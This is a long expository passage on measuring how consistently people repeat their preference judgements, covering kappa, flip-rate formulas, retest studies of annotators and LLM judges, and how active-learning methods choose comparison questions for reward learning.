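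### Keeping the careless people in

A retest measures only the people who come back. Of the 30 annotators who began Abercrombie and colleagues' first task, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. If careless annotators are also more likely to drop out, the retest will overestimate the consistency of the original data. Suppose each question has two options, and in each round half the annotators independently give the opposite of their usual answer 10% of the time, while the other half do so 30% of the time. If everyone returns, they repeat 70% of their answers on average. If half of the noisier group doesn't return, that rises to 74%.

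The researcher can pay people for completing both sessions and compare the first-session answers of those who returned with the answers of those who did not. If the two groups differ greatly in how long they spent per question or how often they agreed with other annotators, the retest sample may be unusual. Repeating a few questions within the first session gives a rough estimate of consistency for everyone, including those who never return.

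Questions with an obvious answer also help identify careless people. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* gave each of its eight annotators two pairs of identical replies, and they gave the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 ratings. For the robot, a recording in which the cup empties over the laptop would serve the same purpose. People who pass such a test can still be inconsistent on harder questions. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent answers persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

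### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of repeated questions that a person answers the same way both times. Someone who tosses a coin will reach 50% on a choice between two options, so many researchers prefer a statistic that allows for chance. The most common is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the raw agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs in each session. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

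Kappa can be 0 despite near-perfect agreement when almost all the answers are the same. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes two annotators who label 100 posts, one of which is hate speech. One annotator finds it and the other labels all 100 as harmless, so they agree 99% of the time but their kappa is 0. Kappa was also 0 in *PairPref* (2026), where one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test materials and the other accepted 199. The arithmetic is correct, because someone who accepts every pair will agree with someone who accepts 199 of them 99.5% of the time, whatever the materials are like. A kappa of 0 here means that the data contain almost no evidence about whether the two annotators would agree on the exceptions.

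In a preference study, kappa also depends on how the researcher labels the answers. Suppose a person picks the wider path in 95% of pairs in each session and repeats 92% of her answers. With the labels "wide" and "straight", chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. If the researcher labels the two paths in each pair X and Y at random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. The kappa of 0.16 means that the retest gives little evidence about which pairs are exceptions to her preference for wide paths, while the 0.84 means that her answers are far from random, which is what matters for estimating a flip rate. A paper that reports only kappa should therefore state the labels, and reporting raw agreement as well is safest.

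### From agreement to a flip rate

It is tempting to read 68% agreement as a flip rate of 32%, but either of the two answers could be the flip. A person gives the same answer twice if she gives her usual answer both times, with probability (1 − ε)², or if she flips both times, with probability ε². The agreement is therefore

a = ε² + (1 − ε)²

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)², so

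ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

With random labels, 2a − 1 also equals kappa. Agreement of 68% gives √0.36 = 0.6 and a flip rate of 0.2. If agreement is below 50%, the formula has no solution. This can happen by chance in a small sample if people answer nearly at random, but in a large sample it suggests position bias or a mistake in matching the swapped sides.

The formula assumes that errors in the two sessions are independent. This fails if people remember their answers, which makes agreement too high, or change their minds, which makes it too low. The formula also assumes that every question has the same flip rate. When flip rates vary, it underestimates both the average flip rate and the information available to a learning program that can identify the easy pairs. For example, if half the pairs are so easy that nobody ever flips and the other half are answered at random, agreement is 75% and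 the formula gives a flip rate of 0.15, although the average is 0.25. At ε = 0.15 an answer carries about 0.40 bits, but the true average for such a program is 0.5. Calculating agreement separately for easy and hard questions corrects this.

### A worked example: choosing between replies that use memory

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* studied whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants supplied queries from their ChatGPT histories, along with details of their habits and recent activities. For each query, a language model wrote one reply with access to some of these details and one without. The participant then used a five-point scale to say whether one reply was much better or slightly better than the other, or whether the two were about the same.

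Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same reply in 51 cases. The study reports these counts and percentages, and the formula gives the rest:

| First answer | Same reply favoured again | Agreement | Flip rate | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
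| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.20 | 0.28 |

At these rates, a "much better" answer is worth about three "slightly better" ones. The choice model predicts a difference in this direction, since people should flip less when the gap is larger. But the difference of 15 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +37 even if every repeat is independent, so the data are also compatible with no difference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* nevertheless cites the low agreement on "slightly better" answers as its reason for testing its models only on the "much better" ones.

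The overall agreement figure is uncertain as well. If the 75 repeats were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 57% to 78%. They are not independent, because each person contributed seven or eight on average and some people are more consistent than others. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's repeats. The value of ρ is unknown, but if it is 0.1, the 75 repeats carry as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 54% to 82%. That corresponds to a flip rate between 0.36 and 0.10, and to between 0.06 and 0.53 bits per answer. With only ten people, even this interval is probably too narrow. A researcher with the raw data could get a better estimate by bootstrapping, which means drawing ten people at random with replacement, recalculating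 the agreement from their answers, and repeating this several thousand times to see how much the figure varies.

Ties complicate the check further. In all 75 repeated pairs, the participant had preferred one reply in the first session. A repeat counted as consistent only if the participant favoured the same reply again, so a switch to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, just like a switch to the other reply. The study does not report how many of the 24 inconsistent answers were ties, but 18% of answers in its main data were, so the number could be substantial. If 12 of the 24 were ties, leaving them out would raise agreement to 81% and the information to 0.51 bits per remaining answer. Counting each tie as half an agreement would give 76% and 0.42 bits. Neither treatment is obviously right, because moving to "about the same" from "slightly better" is a much smaller change of mind than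 moving there from "much better". The best solution is to publish the full table of first answers against second answers, so that readers can apply whichever rule suits their purpose.

The selection of pairs probably made these participants seem more consistent than they would be on ordinary chatbot replies. An automated screen picked the 15 of 100 pairs that differed most because of memory, and large differences tend to make a choice easier. "Much better" answers also seem to have been more common in the retest (46 of 75) than in the main data, where the researchers kept 291 of 673 preferences as clear. If those 291 are exactly the "much better" answers, weighting "much better" and other answers by their shares of the main data lowers agreement from 68% to about 65%. The study does not mention swapping the sides of the replies, so some of the agreement may come from position bias.

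Retest agreement is also easy to misuse as a benchmark. It compares one noisy answer with another, so it is lower than the accuracy a model could reach. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a reward model that predicted 72.8% of clear preferences correctly, and describes this as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9%. But a model that always predicted the person's usual answer would match a single noisy answer with probability 1 − ε, which is about 85% for this group. On these figures, the reward model is still about 12 points below the ceiling.

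### Comparing two question designs

A researcher may want to know whether one way of asking produces more consistent answers than another, for example whether people repeat more of their choices when both of the robot's paths cross the same table. Suppose people repeat 68% of their choices when the tables differ and 78% when the table is the same. The flip rate then falls from 0.20 to 0.13, and the information per answer rises from 0.28 to 0.45 bits, an increase of about 60%. That gain would be well worth having, but detecting it takes more repeats than most studies collect.

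The usual formula for the number of repeats needed in each design is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

where a₁ and a₂ are the two levels of agreement. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 68% and 78% the result is about 305 repeats per design. A study with 75 independent repeats per design would detect the difference less than a third of the time. Halving the difference, to 68% against 73%, raises the requirement to about 1,300.

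These numbers are again for independent repeats. If each person answers ten repeats and these correlate at 0.1, the correction factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and each design needs about 580 repeats from 58 people. With five repeats per person, the factor falls to 1.4, and about 430 repeats from 86 people are enough. The cheaper option depends on how the cost of recruiting a person compares with the cost of keeping them for another few minutes.

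Having the same people answer questions in both designs usually reduces the number further, because a careless person lowers agreement in both, and the effect on the comparison largely cancels out. The researcher should assign each person's questions to the two designs at random and mix them within a session, so that practice and tiredness affect both equally. The pairs of behaviours should also be equally hard to judge in both designs. If the shared-table questions contain pairs with larger gaps in value, agreement will be higher even if sharing the table makes no difference.

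### What high agreement does not prove

People can be consistently wrong, as when the camera angle makes the cup look further from the laptop than it is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the two features with the most weight in predicting people's choices were the number of headings in a reply and its length. People may well find longer replies with more headings more useful, but they may also be judging by appearance. If so, they would probably do the same three days later, and the bias would look like stability in the retest.

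A researcher who suspects a bias can add repeats in which only the suspected cause changes. If annotators repeat 80% of their answers when nothing changes but only 65% when the same path appears from a different camera angle, the angle accounts for the 15-point difference. To test whether headings affect judgements of chatbot replies, an editor could remove the headings and leave the wording unchanged.

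*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* ran a check of this sort, but with new pairs rather than repeats. The researchers took three pairs of replies with quite different content and gave both replies in each pair headings, bullet points, emphasis and the same kinds of stock opening and closing. The eight annotators, whose repeated ratings had never moved by more than one point, rated these pairs as less alike in meaning than ordinary low-similarity pairs, but gave them the same or slightly higher ratings for overall similarity. Three pairs are too few to settle much. The instructions had also allowed annotators to consider presentation, so whether this counts as a bias depends on what the researchers wanted to measure.

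A person can also give consistent answers to a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. The instructions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* told participants that the replies differed in how they used memory, and then asked which they would prefer to receive. Someone who took this as a request to judge the use of memory could give the same answers in both sessions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, and testing statistically whether groups of people respond differently to the same item.

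It also helps to compare retest agreement with agreement between different people. If everyone had the same preferences and changed their answers at the same rate, two people would agree as often as one person agrees with herself. When people agree with themselves much more often than with each other, they probably want different things or understand the question differently. Abercrombie and colleagues propose that high stability with low agreement between people would indicate a subjective question, while low values of both would indicate an ambiguous or difficult one. However, when two researchers read the items and labelled them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, they often disagreed, and their final labels did not significantly predict either kind of agreement. The comparison can show that annotators differ, but researchers still need to ask them why.

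## What repeated questioning has found

The clearest retest figures for people labelling text come from an experiment that Abercrombie and colleagues ran alongside their review. Sixteen American crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. The tasks were to judge whether a text was offensive; whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective; whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither (entailment); and whether an expression such as "it" referred to anything (anaphora).

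| Task | Possible labels | Agreement with own earlier label | Agreement with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

For the two tasks with two labels, the retest formula gives flip rates of about 0.15 (offence) and 0.11 (anaphora). The formula doesn't fit the other two tasks, which have three labels, because a person who changes their answer can switch to either of two others. People agreed most, both with themselves and with each other, on anaphora and offence, although the researchers had expected offence and sentiment to be more subjective than the two linguistic tasks.

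The annotators were about equally consistent. The least consistent repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Each person's figure is based on 200 repeats, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points even if everyone were equally likely to change a label. Removing the worst few annotators would therefore have raised the average very little. However, these were already careful people, since the researchers recruited only workers with a perfect approval record and counted only those who finished both rounds.

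An earlier experiment on hate speech by some of the same researchers found 74.5% agreement over a similar interval. Both experiments recruited from the same platform, so the match between their results is weaker evidence than it looks.

There are few other figures to compare with these. The 56 papers in the review make up less than 0.07% of the archive that Abercrombie and colleagues searched. Many papers in the archive involve no human labelling, so the share among those that do must be higher, but Abercrombie and colleagues don't estimate it. More than half of the 56 are about machine translation, and in these people mostly graded translation quality. Fifteen give too little detail to work out how long the annotators waited before the repeat. When the papers give a reason for collecting repeats, it is usually quality control, and none of them discusses the possibility that an inconsistent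 answer might be informative. The search dates from September 2022, so it misses recent work on chatbots.

### Gambles and policy choices

Economists began repeating questions much earlier, to find out whether people who seemed to violate a theory of choice had really done so or had only made a mistake. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) gave 80 people the same 100 pairs of gambles on two occasions. People made the same choice about three times in four, which corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 0.15. In *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) found that people switched on about one repeated choice in five.

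Some of those switches are deliberate. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same question, a choice between two gambles, three times in a row and told them in advance that it would be repeated. A large majority still changed their answer on at least one question, mainly when neither gamble was clearly better, and some paid a small amount to have a coin decide. Neither forgetting nor a change of mind over several days can explain these switches.

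Deliberate switching violates the retest formula's assumption that flips are independent accidents. Suppose a person always splits three answers to the same question two to one because she likes both options and wants some of each. Only one of the three pairs of answers agrees, so her retest agreement is 33%, lower than the 50% she would get by tossing a coin. It is unclear how often annotators do this. Someone comparing two robot paths gains nothing by varying her choices, but she might think it fair to choose each path some of the time.

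Retests of discrete choice experiments tend to use longer gaps. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, asked German respondents about onshore wind power and repeated the choices nearly a year later. Respondents picked the same option about six times in ten. This rate is lower than those for gambles, but some respondents' preferences probably changed, since in a year people may learn more about wind farms or get one nearby. Surveys of this kind also often include the status quo as a third option, which lowers the agreement expected by chance.

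### Near-duplicates in chatbot feedback

Public datasets of chatbot feedback rarely contain planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar two prompts were on a scale where 1 means identical. They found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores.

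They applied this to two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies, and the similarity threshold was 0.9. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people rated how harmful it would be for a chatbot to comply with a prompt. Nobody there rated the same prompt twice, so the threshold had to be lower, at 0.7. The results were:

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
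|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

Neither percentage is a retest result. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply as well as the same prompt. In the other 71, the replies differed, and the person may have thought one was better. Ghafouri and colleagues then required the replies to come from the same model, which left 44 pairs. This requirement was probably stricter than necessary, since identical replies look the same to a reader whichever model wrote them.

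The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses the same similarity threshold of 0.9 but finds 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The paper does not explain why this differs from the 683 pairs and 19.9%. In the larger set, the inconsistent share hardly changes with similarity, at 54.0% for a threshold of 0.6 and 54.8% for identical prompts. If these pairs measured people's inconsistency, the share should fall as the prompts become more alike. A likely explanation is that most of the pairs contain different replies, because people in PRISM scored several models' replies to the same opening message.

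The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, and that the two scores in a pair differed by 23.7 points on average. Both figures fit the larger set much better than the smaller one. If 80% of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by about 59 points on average for the overall mean to be 23.7. The 44 exact repeats differed by 35 points. The paper suggests that the typical annotator contradicts herself on more than half of repeated items, but these figures make that doubtful.

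### The 44 exact repeats

The 44 exact repeats are better evidence, since the same person scored the same exchange differently, by 15 to 90 points. Besides the 25 non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues classed four cases as measurement artefacts, in which the person seemed to have misread the task. In one, the chatbot had only repeated the user's question, and the annotator scored this obvious failure at 47 one time and 1 the other. They classed the last case as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. The chatbot had agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the annotator scored it at 63 and 85.

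The category depended almost entirely on the type of content. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight involving factual questions, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. This is partly because they relied on content to sort the cases, and one of the factual cases shows the problem with that method. An annotator scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache (a container that people hide for others to find) at 89 and then at 15. She may have had no view about the answer, but she may also have misread it once or moved the slider the wrong way, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

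A change in context could also explain why identical exchanges received different scores, and none of the four categories covers this. People in PRISM often scored an opening reply next to replies from other models. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" might deserve a high score beside a rude reply and a middling one beside a warmer greeting, so a careful annotator could give it both scores.

Most importantly, the paper does not report how many identical exchanges people scored consistently. Finding 44 inconsistent cases among 60 exact repeats would be alarming, but 44 among 600 would mean people stayed within 15 points 93% of the time. The 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but we can't calculate retest agreement without the total number of repeats.

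### Rewording a harmful request

The 673 pairs of harm ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. The other four differed in substance. In one, both prompts asked how to win a child's trust online, but the first concerned children under 12 and the second teenagers aged 14 to 16. A careful person should score those two prompts differently, and the four pairs that differed in substance account for 392 of the 673 observations.

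On the three equivalent pairs, people's scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of observations and by more than 30 points in 17%. These observations, about 82 in total, make up about a third of the 240 counted as inconsistent in the headline figure. On the four other pairs, people scored the less harmful prompt at least 15 points higher in about 8% of observations. Those scores are harder to defend, although this result relies on one researcher's judgement of which prompt was more harmful.

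The three equivalent pairs gave quite different results:

| Topic | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

People agreed with themselves on the harmless question about executives, as expected when almost everyone gives a score near zero. Each person's two scores differed about as much on the app question as on the reactor question, but the app question's two averages are nearly equal because increases and decreases cancelled out. On the reactor question, people tended to find the first wording more harmful, and one annotator gave it 100 and the second wording 0. In the first wording, the user asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and in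 the second, how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. These could reasonably be read as slightly different requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone might object to treating any reworded prompts as equivalent.

The researchers nevertheless attribute any difference between equivalent prompts to the wording. That would be right only if people always gave identical prompts identical scores, and the exact repeats in PRISM show that they sometimes don't. The harm ratings include no exact repeats to serve as a baseline. If 15% of scores moved by more than 30 points on exact repeats, the 17% for reworded prompts would be unremarkable. The follow-up survey also lacks exact repeats. It had 15 participants and two reworded pairs, and two participants (13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart on at least one pair.

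### Inconsistency and lower harm ratings

According to the paper, inconsistent annotators are more permissive. If so, inconsistency would bias the average judgement as well as making it noisier, and collecting more answers from similar annotators would not remove the bias.

The measure behind this claim does not use repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the harm prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, keeping a label only if three language models agreed on it. For each person with at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

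inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance of as many of her scores drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. Most people's average ratio was below 1. People with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between a person's ratio and average score was −0.65.

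But prompts in one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose two people score five privacy requests that range from trivial to serious. The first objects to all of them and gives each a 90, while the second gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Both might give exactly the same scores two weeks later, yet the first person has a ratio of zero and an average of 90, while the second has a much higher ratio and an average of 50. The correlation could therefore arise because stricter people make fewer distinctions within a theme, even if nobody is inconsistent. Measuring how much of it comes from inconsistency would require retesting people on the same prompts.

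Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of a developer dropping the less consistent half of annotators. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority's view on whether its harm score exceeded 50. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. According to its appendix, 17 prompts flipped when all five annotators came from the more consistent half, and 11 when all five came from the less consistent half.

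The paper doesn't show how the counts lead to 18.6%. The dataset has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be 11%. Adding the 11 flips from the other half gives 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two. If it does, filtering out inconsistent annotators changes about one label in nine rather than almost one in five. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, though the abstract describes them as the shift in average ratings from filtering. Dropping one of two equal halves moves the average by half the gap, about 6.6 points.

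Even 11% would matter for a safety dataset, but it is unclear how much of it comes from inconsistency. When annotators are split almost evenly over a prompt, removing any half of them could change the majority. Removing a random half many times and counting the flips would provide a baseline, but the paper reports no such test. It is also unclear whether developers should filter at all, since Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

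Age, education, politics, religion and several psychological measures predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio among 97 annotators, so they would be little help to a developer trying to identify inconsistent people in advance. The ratio differed more between themes than between people, which fits the idea that it depends at least partly on the prompts.

### The same test on model judges

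Repeated questioning is much easier with language models, which developers increasingly use to judge replies, than with people. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three open models the same judging tasks three times, with the same instructions and settings. One task used MT-Bench, a collection of two-turn conversations in which the judge decides which of two chatbots did better or declares a tie. Agreement between runs on this task, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa allows for chance agreement, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, which had the highest alpha, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

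The 61.3% is the share of cases in which all three runs agreed, while a retest of people compares only two answers, so the figures are not directly comparable. If every remaining case split two to one, one of the three pairs of runs would still agree in each, and two runs would agree 74.2% of the time overall. That figure would be lower if some cases produced three different verdicts, but no lower than 61.3%. The best of these judges was therefore about as consistent as people are in many retests. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

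A developer can make a model judge look perfectly consistent by turning off random sampling, so that it gives the same verdict every time. In a test of whether summaries were faithful to their source, this did not improve the verdicts. Qwen 3 scored 79.2% with sampling off and 79.4% on an average run with it on, while the majority of three runs scored 80.6%. Taking the majority helped Llama 3.1 slightly more, raising its score from 59.1% to 61.4%. With sampling off, repeated runs only copy the first answer, just as a person who remembers her earlier answer repeats it.

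### Which figures can be compared

Retest agreement is comparable across studies only when people choose from a similar number of options and the researchers count agreement in a similar way. The closest to a common measure are these:

| Study | Options | Gap | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues, offence | Two labels | Two weeks | 74% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, anaphora | Two labels | Two weeks | 81% |
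| Hey and Orme | Two gambles, or indifferent | Two separate occasions | About 75% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Two chatbot replies, or a tie | Three days | 68% |
| Liebe and colleagues | Wind power policies | Nearly a year | About 60% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier, Qwen 3 | Two conversations, or a tie | Separate runs | 61–74% |

The two labelling results can be compared directly with each other, but only roughly with the result for gambles, where people could also say they were indifferent. Agreement depends strongly on how hard the questions are, and researchers choose the questions, so these results don't show that people repeat about three-quarters of their choices whatever the subject. Abercrombie and colleagues picked items that had divided earlier annotators, and economists often design gambles to be close in value. The memory-use study instead used the replies that differed most,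 yet agreement was lower than in either case. Judging chatbot replies may be harder, but the study had ten people and counted a move to a tie as a reversal, so the difference could easily come from something else.

Ratings do not belong in the table, because the share of inconsistent ratings cannot be converted into a flip rate for pairwise choices. Suppose someone scores two replies at 60 and 40 on Monday and at 90 and 70 on Thursday. Each score has moved by 30 points, twice the threshold that Ghafouri and colleagues used, but she still prefers the first reply by the same margin. If she had scored them at 52 and 48 and then at 48 and 52, each score would have moved by only 4 points, but her preference would have reversed. The harm ratings are even less comparable, since *PluriHarms* had people rate prompts, not replies, and all its annotators were in the United States.

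Ratings can also make people look more consistent than choices would. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* always stayed within one point of their earlier rating, but on a five-point scale two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. Their consistency was still well above chance, and they agreed with themselves much more than with each other. The correlation between different annotators' ratings was 0.69 for how similar two replies were in form, 0.47 for overall similarity and 0.45 for meaning.

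There seems to be no well-known study in which the same people compared the same pairs of robot or game recordings on two occasions. The nearest evidence is the seven-person study in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, where people's comparisons were almost perfect. However, that study measured accuracy against known reward functions, and people can follow a given rule reliably while being inconsistent about what they want themselves. Someone planning a study of the coffee robot could start from the 68% to 81% agreement in the short-gap human studies, which corresponds to flip rates of about 0.2 to 0.1, but should collect repeats early and replace that estimate with a measured one.

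## Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

Researchers can raise retest agreement by choosing pairs that are further apart in value, but an answer that the learning program can already predict is almost useless for training it. A popular early method had the opposite fault, because it favoured pairs whose answers the program couldn't predict, whether or not the person could answer them consistently.

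### Volume removal

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that chooses its own questions by a criterion called volume removal. When the program applies Bayes' rule to an answer, the probabilities of the candidate reward functions add up to less than 1 until it rescales them. The shortfall is the volume removed, and the program picks the question with the largest expected shortfall. In a simulated driving task, this method learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

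Bıyık and colleagues proved that the criterion has a serious flaw, which is that no question scores higher than one showing the same recording twice. Let m be the probability that the person picks the first recording, averaged over all the candidate reward functions. With probability m she picks it, which removes 1 − m of the volume, and with probability 1 − m she picks the other, which removes m. The expected volume removed is therefore

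m(1 − m) + (1 − m)m = 2m(1 − m)

This is largest at m = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Two identical recordings give exactly m = 1/2, so they reach the maximum. But comparing them provides no information, because every candidate loses half its probability and then returns to its original value when the program rescales the total to 1.

Volume removal still works fairly well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the criterion has many local peaks, and a search usually stops at one of them before it finds the useless question. A researcher could also forbid pairs of identical recordings, but this would still allow nearly identical ones, like the two plate speeds in the earlier example.

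### Two questions with the same score

Bıyık and colleagues compare two questions to show what the criterion misses. In question A, the person is equally likely to pick either option whatever her reward function is. For the coffee robot, the options could be two paths that take the same time, stay equally far from the laptop and keep the cup equally level. In question B, she would almost certainly pick the first option under half of the candidate reward functions and the second under the other half.

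Volume removal gives both questions the maximum score of 1/2, because the program is equally unsure of the answer to each. Information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the program's, so question A is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits and question B is worth almost 1 − 0 = 1 bit. (The proof in the paper squares the probabilities before averaging them, which would give question B a score of about 0. The formula that the program computes averages first, and the maximum is 1/2 either way.)

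Most questions fall between these extremes. Suppose that there are two equally likely hypotheses, that they favour opposite paths by the same amount, and that β = 1:

| Gap in value | She picks the path she prefers | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.5 | 0.007 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.5 | 0.47 bits |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.5 | 0.98 bits |

A program that maximises information gain will choose the last of these without a separate instruction to ask easy questions. Computing information gain also takes about as much computation as volume removal.

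### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on four simulated tasks: an abstract control system, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (a wheeled robot with one arm) reaching past obstacles. They generated 500,000 candidate questions from random actions and simulated 100 people with random reward weights. Information gain learned the weights faster in all four tasks. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes on the questions it chose, especially the early ones.

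The simulated people made far fewer mistakes on the program's questions than on the volume-removal questions, but only slightly fewer than on random questions. Much of the improvement therefore reflects how hard the volume-removal questions were. The simulated people also followed the same choice model that the program used to select its questions, so this test could not show whether real people would find the questions easier.

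The researchers recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the task's features, such as speed or distance from obstacles, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

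People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, significantly so for driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, each participant compared the best behaviours according to the reward learned by each method, and people significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because computing its best behaviour would have taken too long.

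The study reports how easy the questions were to answer and the outcome, but not whether people gave the same answers when asked again. Ease and consistency probably go together, since both should rise with the gap in value, but people can find a question easy and still give the same wrong answer each time. The final preferences are better evidence that the answers were useful, because easy but misleading answers would have produced worse behaviour. They don't show whether the improvement came from fewer flips or from questions that would have been more informative even without flips. Repeating a few questions from each method would have helped to separate these explanations.

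Easy questions may have a drawback too. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues mention later research suggesting that questions chosen by information gain can lead people to underestimate what the robot has learned. This makes some sense, because the questions focus on what the robot is still unsure of and rarely show what it has already learned.

### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop asking questions. The researcher gives each question a penalty in bits, which might represent the person's time, and the program subtracts it from the question's information gain. The program should stop when the result is negative for every available question.

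In the earlier example of a repeated question, asking it the first, second and third times yielded 0.28, 0.18 and 0.13 bits. If the robot has no other question to ask, and asking is worthwhile only when it yields more than 0.15 bits, the robot should ask twice and then stop.

The proof relies on answers overlapping, so that a list of questions can't yield more information than the sum of what each would yield if the robot asked it now. So if no single question is worth asking now, no list of questions is either.

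However, this argument only covers lists fixed in advance, whereas the robot chooses each question after hearing the last answer. Suppose the person cares about either the laptop or the tilt of the cup, and wants either a little care or a lot, giving four equally likely hypotheses. The first question asks which of the two she cares about. She gives the wrong answer 11% of the time, so the question yields 0.5 bits. A second question asks how much care she wants near the laptop. She answers it perfectly if she cares about the laptop and at random if she doesn't, so it also yields 0.5 bits. A third question does the same for tilt. If every question costs 0.55 bits, the robot stops at once under the rule. But if it asks the first question anyway, the follow-up that matches her answer yields 0.89 bits, and the two together yield 1.39 bits for a total cost of 1.10.

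The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing the best question at each step comes close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues withdrew that guarantee in the later version because an earlier answer can make a question more useful, as in this example. They kept the stopping rule, which is still a reasonable rule of thumb.

Setting the cost is the harder problem in practice, because in a study with real people someone has to decide how many bits of information a minute of a person's time is worth. The researchers used 100 simulated people to tune the cost so that it matched the point where learning levelled off, and the rule then worked well on 100 new ones. Their cost also favoured pairs that differed mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret.

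### How far apart the options should be

Suppose two paths differ only in clearance, and the researcher wants to know w, the value this person places on each extra centimetre. If Δ is the difference in clearance, the gap in value is wΔ, and she picks the wider path with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βwΔ)). The information that her answer carries about w is

I = β²Δ²p(1 − p)

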